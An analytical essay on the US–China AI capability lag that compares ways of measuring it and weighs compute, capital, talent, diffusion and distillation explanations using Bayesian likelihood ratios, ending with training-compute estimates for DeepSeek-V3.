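# Testing explanations of the US–China AI gap: which observations would tell them apart

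## The gap and five explanations for it

The most capable AI models come from a handful of American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) release models of the same measured ability some months later. The capability lag is the time between an American model reaching a level of measured ability and the first Chinese model doing so. Most analysts accept that there is a lag, but they disagree about its length and, more sharply, about its cause. The usual explanations are a shortage of computing power, talent or capital; the time new methods take to spread; and Chinese reliance on copying the outputs of American models. The cause matters for policy because limits on chip sales will do little to slow Chinese developers if what they mainly lack is capital.

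### Chips, training and export controls

A large AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the model makes predictions about vast amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. A large training run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The American company Nvidia is the leading designer of these chips. Their processing power is called compute, and researchers measure the compute used in a training run in FLOP, or arithmetic operations.

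Developers also need chips to run finished models, which calculate every answer afresh, and to run the experiments researchers use to find out what works. Most compute spending at AI labs goes to these experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry. A developer short of chips can therefore test fewer ideas and serve fewer customers, whatever the size of the models it trains.

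Export controls are government limits on what firms may sell abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment that makes them. Chinese developers make do with weaker chips, domestic chips, and advanced chips that they smuggle in or rent. Their own government also restricts them because it wants them to buy Chinese chips, as Dan Wang notes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026).

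### Measuring the lag

To say that one model has reached the level of another, analysts need a common scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the most careful attempt at one. It combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, by a method from educational testing called item response theory. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, gives a clear account of it. Each model has one unknown number, its capability C. Each benchmark has two: a difficulty D, and a slope a that reflects how sharply scores on it rise with capability. In the usual form of such models the expected score is

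1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

so that a model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark scores 50%. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together, choosing the values that best reproduce the scores on record. Models need not have taken the same tests, and a hard benchmark counts as hard without anyone assigning it a weight.

On this scale, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. Epoch AI calculates the lag for each day by taking the best Chinese score and counting back to the last day when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

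Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, while the best American models are closed. The gap between open and closed models is therefore closely related to the US–China gap. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. This estimate uses a lenient rule. Epoch AI re-estimated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average is six months.

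The two groups were 8 points apart on average, and the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models of September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Dividing the 8 points by that rate gives a third estimate of the gap from the same data, just under seven months.

### One model, six lags

The choice of method became a public matter in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Until then, as reported in Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of six to twelve months. In April the US government's AI testing centre had put DeepSeek about eight months behind. Kimi K3 then placed third on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, behind two American models that were only weeks old. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute,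 a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, an argument covered in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

Had it? Models come out at irregular intervals, so a new Chinese model almost never matches an American one exactly. It falls between two of them. Measuring from the next American model above gives the shorter lag, because that model is the more recent; measuring from the next one below gives the longer. A third option is to fit a smooth line through each country's best models and read off the distance between the lines. All of these look backward, asking how long ago the Americans stood where the Chinese stand now. One can also look forward and ask when Chinese models will reach the present American level. scaling01 worked out most of the combinations for Kimi K3:

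| Scale | Method | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | next American model above / below | 1.2 / 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index | fitted lines | 2.9 |
| ECI (preliminary score) | next American model above | 4.4 |
| ECI (preliminary score) | next American model below | 5.3 |
| ECI (preliminary score) | fitted lines | 6.1 |
| ECI | forward, until the Chinese trend reaches Claude Mythos Preview | 11 |

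The ECI rows are easy to check. Kimi K3, which appeared on 16 July, scored between GPT-5.3 Codex (released on 5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March). The forward figure, with a 90% range of roughly nine to fourteen months, is less certain because it depends on the Chinese trend continuing and on an estimated score for Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model available only to selected users from April 2026.

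The estimated gap depends more on the choice of scale than on the choice of method. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is strong on these but much weaker elsewhere. The Decoder reported that it led a leaderboard for web-page coding but scored only about 39% on a set of expert mathematics problems, on which some American models scored close to 90%. The ECI is the better guide to the general lag, and it puts Kimi K3 four to six months behind. The blogger thezvi gave a similar estimate in *On Kimi K3*, based on judgement, of at least four months, with a median guess of six.

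Estimates from autumn 2026 also vary. Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in November. Later that month, Ahmed (2026) forecast in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall nine months behind under chip controls and a crackdown on copying. Some results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot introduced in October, suggest a smaller gap. It ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index at launch, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. On another index, it matched an earlier American model within 93 days. But it scored only 46 or 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Six to nine months fairly summarizes informed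 opinion at the end of 2026. This estimate is less precise than the ECI figures, and differs from them partly because commentators consider factors the index leaves out.

Most of those omissions make the measured lag too short. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones. Leading American labs also hold back some of their best models. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its official launch. scaling01 estimates that longer safety testing in the United States could add a month to the true lag.

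### Why 2.7% and several months can both be right

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, a yearly statistical survey of the field, seems to contradict all this. Published in April, it says the performance gap between the two countries "has effectively closed". Business Today (2026) reported that, as of March, Anthropic's top model led by only 2.7%. That figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Rogelberg (2026) also took this figure to mean that China had nearly caught up.

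Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which only the differences are meaningful. If the leader's rating is around 1,500, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, which under the standard chess formula means the leader wins about 56% of the votes. The percentage depends partly on where the scale starts, so adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing the odds.

Even a sound percentage measures how far apart two models score on one day, not how many months one trails the other. The lag also depends on how fast scores rise. If the best American models gain 40 points in six months, a 40-point gap is a six-month lag. A small gap can therefore mean a long lag where scores rise slowly. Arena scores may well rise slowly near the top, because voters who ask everyday questions have trouble telling two very good answers apart.

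Other percentages need the same care. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, put the gap at 9% in May 2026 and a record-low 6% in June, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the preceding year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3%. A falling series like this is some evidence that China is catching up, provided the tests stay the same, but it cannot be compared with the Stanford figure or converted into months.

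### The five explanations

The compute explanation holds that Chinese developers lag because they cannot get enough advanced chips, whatever they can pay, and that the lag would shrink if they could. Epoch AI makes the fullest case for it. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A lab with less compute can make up for this only through efficiency gains that help it more than its rivals. Epoch AI considers three ways to get them. Inventing better methods than the leaders is unlikely to work, because the experiments also require chips. Copying the leaders' methods helps somewhat, and training on their models' outputs helps more. Together these probably fall short of a factor of ten, and Epoch AI concludes that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. It acknowledges that the evidence is thin.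 Data on total compute budgets are scarce, and it describes its claim that a steady compute gap accounts for a steady capability lag as a weak guess.

The tenfold figure also measures spending, so it fits the capital explanation just as well. On that explanation, Chinese developers lack the revenue and investment to pay for compute and staff, even where chips are for sale. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.* puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The true ratio is smaller, since private totals leave out Chinese state funds. Wang gives money a good deal of weight. American labs earn far more, while Chinese ones sell into a weak domestic economy and work under a government that has humbled successful entrepreneurs before. But Wang still treats compute as the one giant constraint, while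 a supporter of the capital explanation would have to rank money above compute.

The talent explanation is that the best researchers, or the know-how they carry and never write down, are concentrated in American labs. The usual evidence is pay. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are about double even after adjusting for prices, and Epoch AI suspects this is part of the reason most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But China has more researchers overall, according to Wang, so the explanation has to be about a small group at the top or about knowledge that passes only between colleagues. It is also hard to separate from the first two explanations, because Wang describes Chinese researchers as going to America for the salaries and the compute as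 well as the company of other talented people. If so, some of the lag that talent explains is itself due to money and chips.

On the diffusion explanation, the lag is just the time others take to learn of new methods, understand them and rebuild them. ("Diffusion" often also refers to the use of AI by firms and the public, but that is adoption, a separate matter.) In a list of possible reasons for Chinese progress, scaling01 suggests that following is easier than leading because the frontier models reveal which direction works. Epoch AI reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, and that several labs followed OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. It also points out that a follower that understood a new method on the day of release would still need a training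 run of perhaps three months. With some time added for working out the method, the total comes close to the observed lag, even without a chip shortage. Epoch AI nonetheless doubts that copying makes up for much. Methods flow in both directions, and MiniMax and Zhipu still use more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they would hardly do if they could just copy finished recipes.

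The distillation explanation has become the most political of the five. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. If this explanation is right, the lag stays short because Chinese developers train on American models' outputs, and there is a lag at all because they must wait for those models before they can copy them. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. By September 2026 US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation, though analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) did not think it was the only explanation for the short lag.

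Epoch AI estimates that distillation helps as much as having several times the compute, though the evidence is patchy. The best example is DeepSeek's R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A much smaller Alibaba model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% after training on R1's outputs. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%, so a copy cannot be arbitrarily small. Distillation also needs little data. About 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. The main limit is that broad reasoning ability also seems to need large-scale reinforcement learning, which a copier still has to do itself. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeds.

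### Two questions, often run together

Compute and capital mainly explain why there is a gap, since a developer with a tenth of the resources ought to be behind. Distillation mainly explains why the gap is not larger, because it lets a developer stay close despite having fewer resources. Having to wait for the original model before distilling it may still account for some of the delay.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chip shortage alone would put Chinese developers 18 months behind, and that distillation recovers 11 of those months, leaving the observed lag of seven. Someone who says the chip shortage causes the gap is right, and so is someone who says distillation explains why the gap is seven months rather than 18. They would seem to disagree only because neither has said which question they are answering.

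Press articles regularly get this wrong. China Services Info, for example, infers from the small gap in the Stanford figures that having more money no longer buys a decisive lead. That doesn't follow, because money may be buying a large lead that something else then reduces. The gap could be just as small if money hardly mattered, so its size doesn't show which is the case.

Talent and diffusion are each used to explain both why the gap exists and why it is not larger. People cite the concentration of top researchers in America to explain why China is behind, and the ingenuity of Chinese engineers working with few chips to explain why it is not further behind. Diffusion produces a lag because learning takes time, but it also limits the lag because other labs can eventually rebuild what one lab has discovered. Anyone who cites talent or diffusion has to say which effect they mean, because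 the two effects would respond differently to the same change in policy.

In the post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make a related distinction between homegrown Chinese capabilities, which rest on domestic compute, talent and data, and US-derived ones, which rest on sources such as distillation, smuggled chips and returning researchers. They want to know what would happen to the gap if American labs slowed down. Even if two followers had the same lag today, one that depends on American outputs would soon run short of anything new to copy, while one that depends on its own chips and researchers would keep catching up.

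## What each explanation predicts, and when an observation can decide between them

A fact that fits one explanation is no reason to prefer it if a rival explanation fits the fact equally well. The history of the gap is an example. On the ECI, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about 26 points in September 2023, about 3 points in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and about 9 points in November 2025. These approximate values come from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by SCSP, a Washington policy group.

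Most of the explanations could account for both the dip and the rebound. Chinese labs may have rebuilt OpenAI's reasoning method quickly, then had to wait for newer methods to spread. Reasoning models may have needed little compute at first and much more later. R1 may have owed much to outputs from American models that later became harder to get, or American labs may have raised so much money in 2025 that they widened the gap again. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark data alone cannot separate home-grown progress from gains due to distillation.

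### How much an observation is worth

Intelligence analysts have the same difficulty when they try to work out a foreign government's plans. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles written for CIA analysts, Heuer (1999) uses the word "diagnosticity" for how well evidence tells explanations apart (in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*). A doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but it hardly helps to identify the illness because many illnesses cause it.

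The chapter's worked example, which uses invented evidence, is about whether Iraq would retaliate for an American bombing in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein doesn't help answer this, because he might say the same thing whatever he intended. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are evidence that Iraq will retaliate, because they are more likely if it is planning to strike.

Statements by interested parties in the AI dispute deserve similar treatment. Osmonbekov reported that China's foreign ministry called the distillation accusations groundless, but the ministry would presumably have done so whether or not they were true. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) attributes the small size of the gap to Chinese talent, loopholes in the chip controls and distillation. Anthropic sells competing models and has a commercial interest in tighter rules, so its opinion alone is weak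 evidence. Any account records behind its accusations would be stronger evidence if outsiders could check them.

Probability theory makes the idea exact. Take an observation E and two explanations, A and B. The likelihood ratio is the probability of E if A is true, divided by the probability of E if B is true. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, gives the effect of E on the choice between them:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)].

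The odds after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same, even if the observation is striking.

Suppose a Chinese lab caps how much its customers may use its model. The probabilities that follow are invented to show the arithmetic. If the compute explanation is right, the lab cannot get enough chips to serve everyone, so a cap is likely, say with probability 0.8. If the capital explanation is right, the lab cannot afford enough chips, and a similar cap has a probability of, say, 0.6. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.3. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely would raise their probability for compute from 50% to 57%, a change hardly large enough to justify collecting the data.

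The same cap is better evidence against the talent explanation. A lab short of brilliant researchers has no particular reason to ration its customers, so the probability of seeing the cap under that explanation might be 0.3, and the ratio 2.7. How useful an observation is therefore depends on which two explanations are being compared.

Suppose that some Chinese labs lose the chips they were renting abroad and fall behind over the following year, while labs that did not depend on rented chips keep pace. If advanced chips are unavailable at any price, the first group cannot replace what it lost, and this pattern is likely, with a probability of say 0.7. If money is the real limit, those labs can spend the saved rent on other chips and should fall behind only slightly, though a failed training run or two might still produce the pattern by chance, say with probability 0.2. The likelihood ratio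 is therefore 3.5. Someone who gave the compute explanation even odds would move to 78%, and someone who started at 20% would move to 47%. The test is useful, but someone who doubted the compute explanation beforehand could reasonably still doubt it.

This test is useful partly because it could favour either explanation. If the labs that lost chips kept pace, the probability of that result would be 0.3 on the compute explanation and 0.8 on the capital explanation, which would favour capital by 2.7 to 1. For usage caps, the absence of a cap is more informative than its presence. The probability that a lab has no cap is 0.2 on the compute explanation and 0.4 on the capital explanation, so finding no cap would favour capital by 2 to 1. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* urges analysts to record what is missing as well as what is there.

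Ratios from separate observations multiply, so weak evidence can add up. Five caps with a ratio of 1.33 each would together favour compute by 4.2 to 1, more than the rented-chip test does. But this works only if the observations are independent, assuming a given explanation is true. Caps at five Chinese labs in the same month are not independent, because the labs buy in the same chip market and watch one another's prices. Multiplying all five ratios would largely count one observation five times.

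### Eight observations and what they should look like

The best observation would have a likelihood ratio extreme enough to rule out an explanation. Platt (1964) argued in *Strong Inference* that molecular biology and high-energy physics were moving faster than other sciences because their researchers routinely looked for ways to rule out hypotheses. They wrote down several hypotheses, designed and ran an experiment whose possible outcomes would each rule out at least one, and then repeated the process with the hypotheses that remained.

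Platt gives an example from organic chemistry. There should be five ways to attach two substituents to a benzene ring if its bonds alternate between two kinds, but only three if all the bonds are equivalent. Chemists found three, without needing a precise measurement.

Critics have since accused Platt of idealising the sciences he praised. A more obvious obstacle to applying his method to the Chinese lag is that nobody can give extra chips to a random half of China's labs and wait a year. The procedure in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* suits people who have to rely on whatever evidence is available. The analyst lists the explanations across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side, then considers, row by row, how probable that item of evidence would be under each explanation.

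Each column of the matrix below shows what one explanation predicts if it is the main cause of the Chinese lag. Many entries follow from Epoch AI's arguments about what a lab with few chips can and cannot do, and the others follow from the explanations themselves.

| Observation | Compute | Talent | Capital | Diffusion | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the best Chinese models | Far below American levels | Near American levels, with weaker results per FLOP | Far below, and lowest at poor labs | Near American levels, but spent on older methods | Low for the ability reached |
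| Scale of reinforcement learning | Small; grows with chip supply | Large enough, but yields less | Small; grows after fundraising | Small at first; catches up within months | Stays small, as copied outputs replace it |
| Serving limits | Tight, and still tight after fundraising | No tighter than in America | Tight; ease after fundraising | No tighter than in America | No tighter than in America |
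| Hardest tasks | Gap widest where tasks use most compute | Gap widest where methods are unpublished | Gap smaller at rich labs | Gap wide on new kinds of task, then narrows | Gap widest on tasks unlike those copied |
| Spending | Extra money buys few chips; lag unchanged | Extra money helps only if it wins top researchers | Extra money shortens the lag | Extra money hardly changes the lag | Lag stays short on low spending |
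| Differences among Chinese labs | Labs with most chips lead | Labs with the best researchers lead | Richest labs lead | All labs trail by a similar time | Labs that copy most lead |
| Loss of distillation | Lag grows a little, most at labs with few chips | Lag hardly changes | Lag grows a little, most at poor labs | Lag hardly changes | Lag grows sharply |
| Loss of chips | Lag grows at the labs affected | Lag hardly changes | Lag hardly changes, as labs buy elsewhere | Lag hardly changes | Lag hardly changes while outputs remain available |

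No row separates all five explanations. Low training compute would count against talent and diffusion but leave the case for compute, capital and distillation largely unchanged. Serving limits would do much the same, except that they would also count against distillation. Compute and capital are easier to tell apart after a lab raises a large sum. Money was the limit if the lab soon has more chips and a shorter lag, but not if it pays more for the same number of chips or leaves the money unspent.

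A lab's spending, chip stock and choice of methods all reflect its own strengths and plans, and a well-run lab may have more of everything, which makes it harder to tell which of them explains its position. In the table's last two rows, the change comes from outside, when a government or supplier cuts the lab off. A later fall in the lab's position is then easier to attribute to the loss, although labs that expect a cut-off can stockpile beforehand.

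Once the rows are complete, the analyst reads down the columns and looks for entries that the evidence contradicts. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* ranks explanations by how little evidence there is against them, because anyone can list many facts that fit almost any reasonable explanation. If a lab lost a large part of its chips and kept pace for a year, that would be strong evidence against the compute explanation. A lab with ample funds that could not shorten its lag would be evidence against the capital explanation. The distillation explanation would be very hard to defend if labs lost access to American outputs and the gap did not change. The talent explanation is harder to refute, since nobody has a good measure of unwritten know-how that does not rely on the results it is supposed to explain.

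### Why the causes are hard to pull apart

More than one explanation can apply to the same lab. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese labs, particularly startups, are short of compute because of both American export controls and limited capital. Chan (2026) compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

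Part of the difference in spending may be an effect of the controls, which makes the comparison weaker evidence for the capital explanation than it appears. A company that cannot buy the best chips has less to spend money on, and investors have less reason to fund it. We don't know how large this effect is, because nobody has seen what Alibaba would spend in an open market.

Talent depends in turn on money and chips, which help draw Chinese researchers to America, as Wang notes in Freedom Frequency. Talent probably also brings in money, since a famous team attracts investors. Labs would therefore tend to rank similarly whether an analyst measured the quality of their researchers, their funds or their chips, and whichever of the three the analyst chose would appear to explain the results.

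Distillation causes a different kind of confusion. It partly replaces compute, so the labs with the fewest chips have the most reason to use it. The labs that distill most might then have the weakest models even though distillation had helped them, just as people who take a medicine are on average sicker than people who don't. A lab that gained chips might also distill less, so its scores would barely change, and an observer who knew only about the chips would wrongly conclude that they made no difference.

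Several causes may also operate at once. Chan attributes the short lag to some combination of efficient models, smuggled chips, compute abroad, distillation and other factors. We can still apply Bayes' rule if each hypothesis is that a different cause is the largest, since only one of them can be true, but the evidence will then be weaker.

Suppose losing distillation would have a 0.8 probability of noticeably lengthening the lag if distillation is the main cause, and a 0.2 probability if compute is the only cause. A noticeably longer lag would then be 4 times as likely under the first explanation as under the second. If compute is the largest cause and distillation is second, the 0.2 might rise to 0.5, and the ratio would fall to 1.6. Mixed explanations are more realistic than single-cause ones, which also makes them harder to refute.

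The list of five may also be missing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. The entrepreneur 祁 (2026) suggests this in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (roughly, "Why are American models ahead again?") to explain why the United States seems to have pulled away in the second half of 2026. Epoch AI had raised the same possibility in April, noting that companies with more compute can run more copies of the best models on their own research, which could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stayed fixed.

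This is partly a sixth explanation and partly an extension of the compute explanation, since running those copies takes chips. But a Chinese lab given the chips would still lack the best American models to run on them.

A likelihood ratio doesn't show whether the true cause is missing from the list of explanations. If an observation has a probability of 0.07 under one explanation and 0.02 under another, the ratio is 3.5, the same as for 0.7 and 0.2. But with the lower pair, the observation was unlikely under both explanations, which is a reason to suspect that the list omits the true cause. The probabilities are therefore worth keeping, even though only their ratio enters Bayes' rule.

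### Counting months instead of choosing a winner

If several causes are at work, it may seem better to ask how many months each contributes than which explanation is true. A cause's contribution is naturally defined as the present lag minus the lag there would be without that cause. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* uses this approach to examine how far China's chip industry would have got without the controls.

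Sometimes the contributions can be added together. Suppose that ability depends on effective compute, meaning the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used on them, and that the frontier's effective compute doubles every three months. (These numbers are invented too.) A developer with an eighth of the chips is three doublings, or nine months, behind. If its methods are also half as efficient, it is one more doubling, or three months, behind, which makes the total lag twelve months. The lags can be added even though the two handicaps multiply, because each doubling takes the same time.

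The contributions no longer add up to the total lag when one handicap causes another. Anthropic argues that better algorithms both depend on compute and multiply its effect, since researchers find them by running experiments that need chips. Suppose the developer's methods are worse only because it can run too few experiments. Enough chips would then eventually remove all twelve months of lag, while better methods alone would remove three. Adding these contributions gives fifteen months, three more than the actual lag, because the three months due to worse methods are counted twice.

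Interaction causes a deeper problem. Anthropic also says that Chinese labs have neither enough domestic compute nor the revenue and capital to pay for it. If both are true, relieving one shortage may do little until someone relieves the other. With invented figures for the lag in months, the possibilities might be:

| | Advanced chips restricted | Advanced chips freely on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese labs' capital as now | 12 | 10 |
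| Capital at American levels | 9 | 2 |

The number of months attributed to the restrictions depends on whether they are lifted before or after the labs get more capital. Lifting them today would shorten the gap by two months, because the labs could not afford many more chips. Lifting them after the labs had become rich would shorten it by seven. More capital would shorten the gap by three months if it came first and eight if it came second. Both changes together would shorten it by ten months, so the restrictions' share is 20% or 70%, depending on the order.

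Economists sometimes average each cause's contribution over the possible orders, a rule called the Shapley value, which here attributes 4.5 months to the restrictions and 5.5 to capital. The rule treats both causes symmetrically, but it is only a convention, and neither number is a prediction of what would happen if the US lifted the restrictions.

Forecasting the effect of a particular change avoids the difficulty, because the forecaster states what stays the same. tilmanr and Schaeffer ask a question of this kind about an American slowdown. They single out distillation among the American sources of Chinese ability, partly because it could matter a great deal and partly because it is relatively fixable. A cause can deserve attention because it is fixable, even if its share of the lag is impossible to define.

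### Explanations that survive every result

Platt proposed asking of any explanation which experiment could disprove it, because a theory that fits every result predicts nothing. He tells of a chemist who explained to a class why a certain bond was longer in one compound than in another. When a student pointed out that the table showed it was shorter, the chemist replied that this was still easy to understand and gave a second reason.

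The compute explanation can also be stretched to fit any result. A chip shortage can explain why Chinese models fall behind, but also why they keep up, if it forced Chinese engineers to use compute more efficiently. An analyst quoted by Osmonbekov says that Chinese labs, because they had less compute, found algorithms that cut the complexity of a central calculation in language models by an order of magnitude. Both effects may well be real, but invoking whichever one fits the latest result doesn't test the explanation. To test it, its proponents would have to say beforehand how much of the lost performance efficiency can recover.

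An assumption added to defend an explanation is sometimes legitimate. In *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), the research organisation RAND argued that DeepSeek's success at the start of 2025 exposed gaps in the early export rules and did not show that controls cannot work. RAND gave a reason that others can check. DeepSeek said it had trained its V3 model on Nvidia's H800, a chip that complied with the October 2022 rules but matched the performance of the restricted H100. The US government did not ban the H800 until a year after those rules.

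The argument also implies that DeepSeek would have had more difficulty with the H20, whose computational performance was 6.7 times worse. That claim could turn out to be false, and it is fair to repair an explanation with an added assumption if the assumption creates a new way for the explanation to be proved wrong.

Other defences run less risk of being proved wrong. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) says that export controls may eventually constrain China more if training continues to need ever larger clusters of chips. The reasoning is sensible, because China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, along with more power and engineering. But the prediction has no date, so defenders of this view can always explain a narrow gap in any given year by saying that the controls have not taken full effect yet.

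Anthropic makes a more specific forecast, that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stops both distillation and the evasion of chip controls. The number and date make the forecast easier to test, but the condition is too vague. If the lead in 2028 is still six months, a defender of the forecast can say that some loophole stayed open, and one always will. The forecast becomes testable only if someone states now how much smuggling and distillation could continue with the condition still counting as met.

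The distillation explanation is especially easy to defend against contrary evidence because copying is partly hidden. SCSP describes "transfer stations", intermediaries that pass requests to American models while hiding where the requests come from. If American companies block the known accounts and the lag does not grow, a defender can say that the copying continued undetected.

*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* discusses the American failure to foresee India's 1998 nuclear tests, when officials had reported no indication that a test was near. It recommends asking, before relying on an absence of evidence, whether one could realistically expect to see any. Hidden copying may leave no trace, and if so, finding none is not evidence for or against it.

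For these reasons, the predictions need to be fixed before the result is known. The last step of Heuer's procedure is to name in advance the developments that would change one's mind, which makes them harder to explain away later.

The measure of the gap also needs to be chosen in advance. 祁 reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth in the world to twelfth when Artificial Analysis revised the tests in its index in late October. He thinks the revision was reasonable because the new tests give more weight to long and difficult work. He may be right, but anyone who chose between the two versions after seeing the results could report either that China was close behind or that the gap was widening.

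A usable prediction about rented chips would specify the labs, the measurement scale, the date and the size of the effect. For example, it could be that twelve months after access ends, the labs that had rented most will have lost at least three months on the ECI relative to those that had rented least. A year is long enough for several months of experiments and a new training run. Before the year began, supporters of the compute and capital explanations would each write down the probability they assign to this outcome. If their probabilities were close, they would know early that the test could not settle their argument.

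The chip controls and the distillation crackdown that Ahmed describes also overlap in time, so if the whole Chinese group falls behind in 2027, the result will fit both explanations. Comparing labs that differ in their exposure to the two measures gets around this problem. By Anthropic's count, which SCSP repeats as an allegation, operators linked to Alibaba exchanged more than 28.8 million messages with Claude, and DeepSeek about 150,000. If labs that did little distillation but relied heavily on rented chips fall behind, the loss of chips is the more likely cause. The loss of distillation is more likely if the labs that fall behind distilled heavily but own their chips.

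## How much compute goes into Chinese models

If the best Chinese models were trained with little compute, that would count against the talent and diffusion explanations. Developers seldom publish a total in FLOP, but they often publish enough about open-weight models for outsiders to work it out.

### Two ways to count the operations

The first method needs only the size of the model and the amount of training data:

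training compute ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. Most large Chinese models are "mixtures of experts", which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for any one token. For these models N counts only the active parameters, meaning those that a single token uses.

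DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, is the best-documented case. According to DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and its main training stage (pre-training) used 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The second method multiplies the hours the chips ran by their peak speed and by their utilisation, the share of that peak they achieved. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, 2.664 million of them for pre-training. For the chips to perform 3.3 × 10^24 operations in the pre-training hours, each had to average about 343 trillion a second. The H800's peak is 989 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic, so the implied utilisation is 35%.

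DeepSeek's engineers later published their own measurements in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). They put utilisation at 44%, or 432 trillion operations a second, when attention (the part of the model that relates each token to the others) is counted for every pair of tokens. Counting only the half of attention that the model needs gives 39%, or 385 trillion. The simple formula 6ND gives 343 trillion, and its omission of attention explains the difference almost exactly. The two measurements differ by half of the attention operations, or 47 trillion, so the half that the model needs is also 47 trillion. Subtracting that from 385 trillion leaves 338 trillion, within 2% of the formula's result.

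Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025) gives a third utilisation figure, 23%, calculated on a different basis. Epoch AI assumed a slower version of the H800 and measured V3 against the chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a faster format that DeepSeek used for much of the training. The choice of utilisation figure hardly affects compute estimates for V3, because the token count is known, but it matters a great deal when a developer gives only chip-hours. In its estimates for MiniMax and Zhipu, Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 15% to 35%, which alone makes the highest estimate more than twice the lowest.

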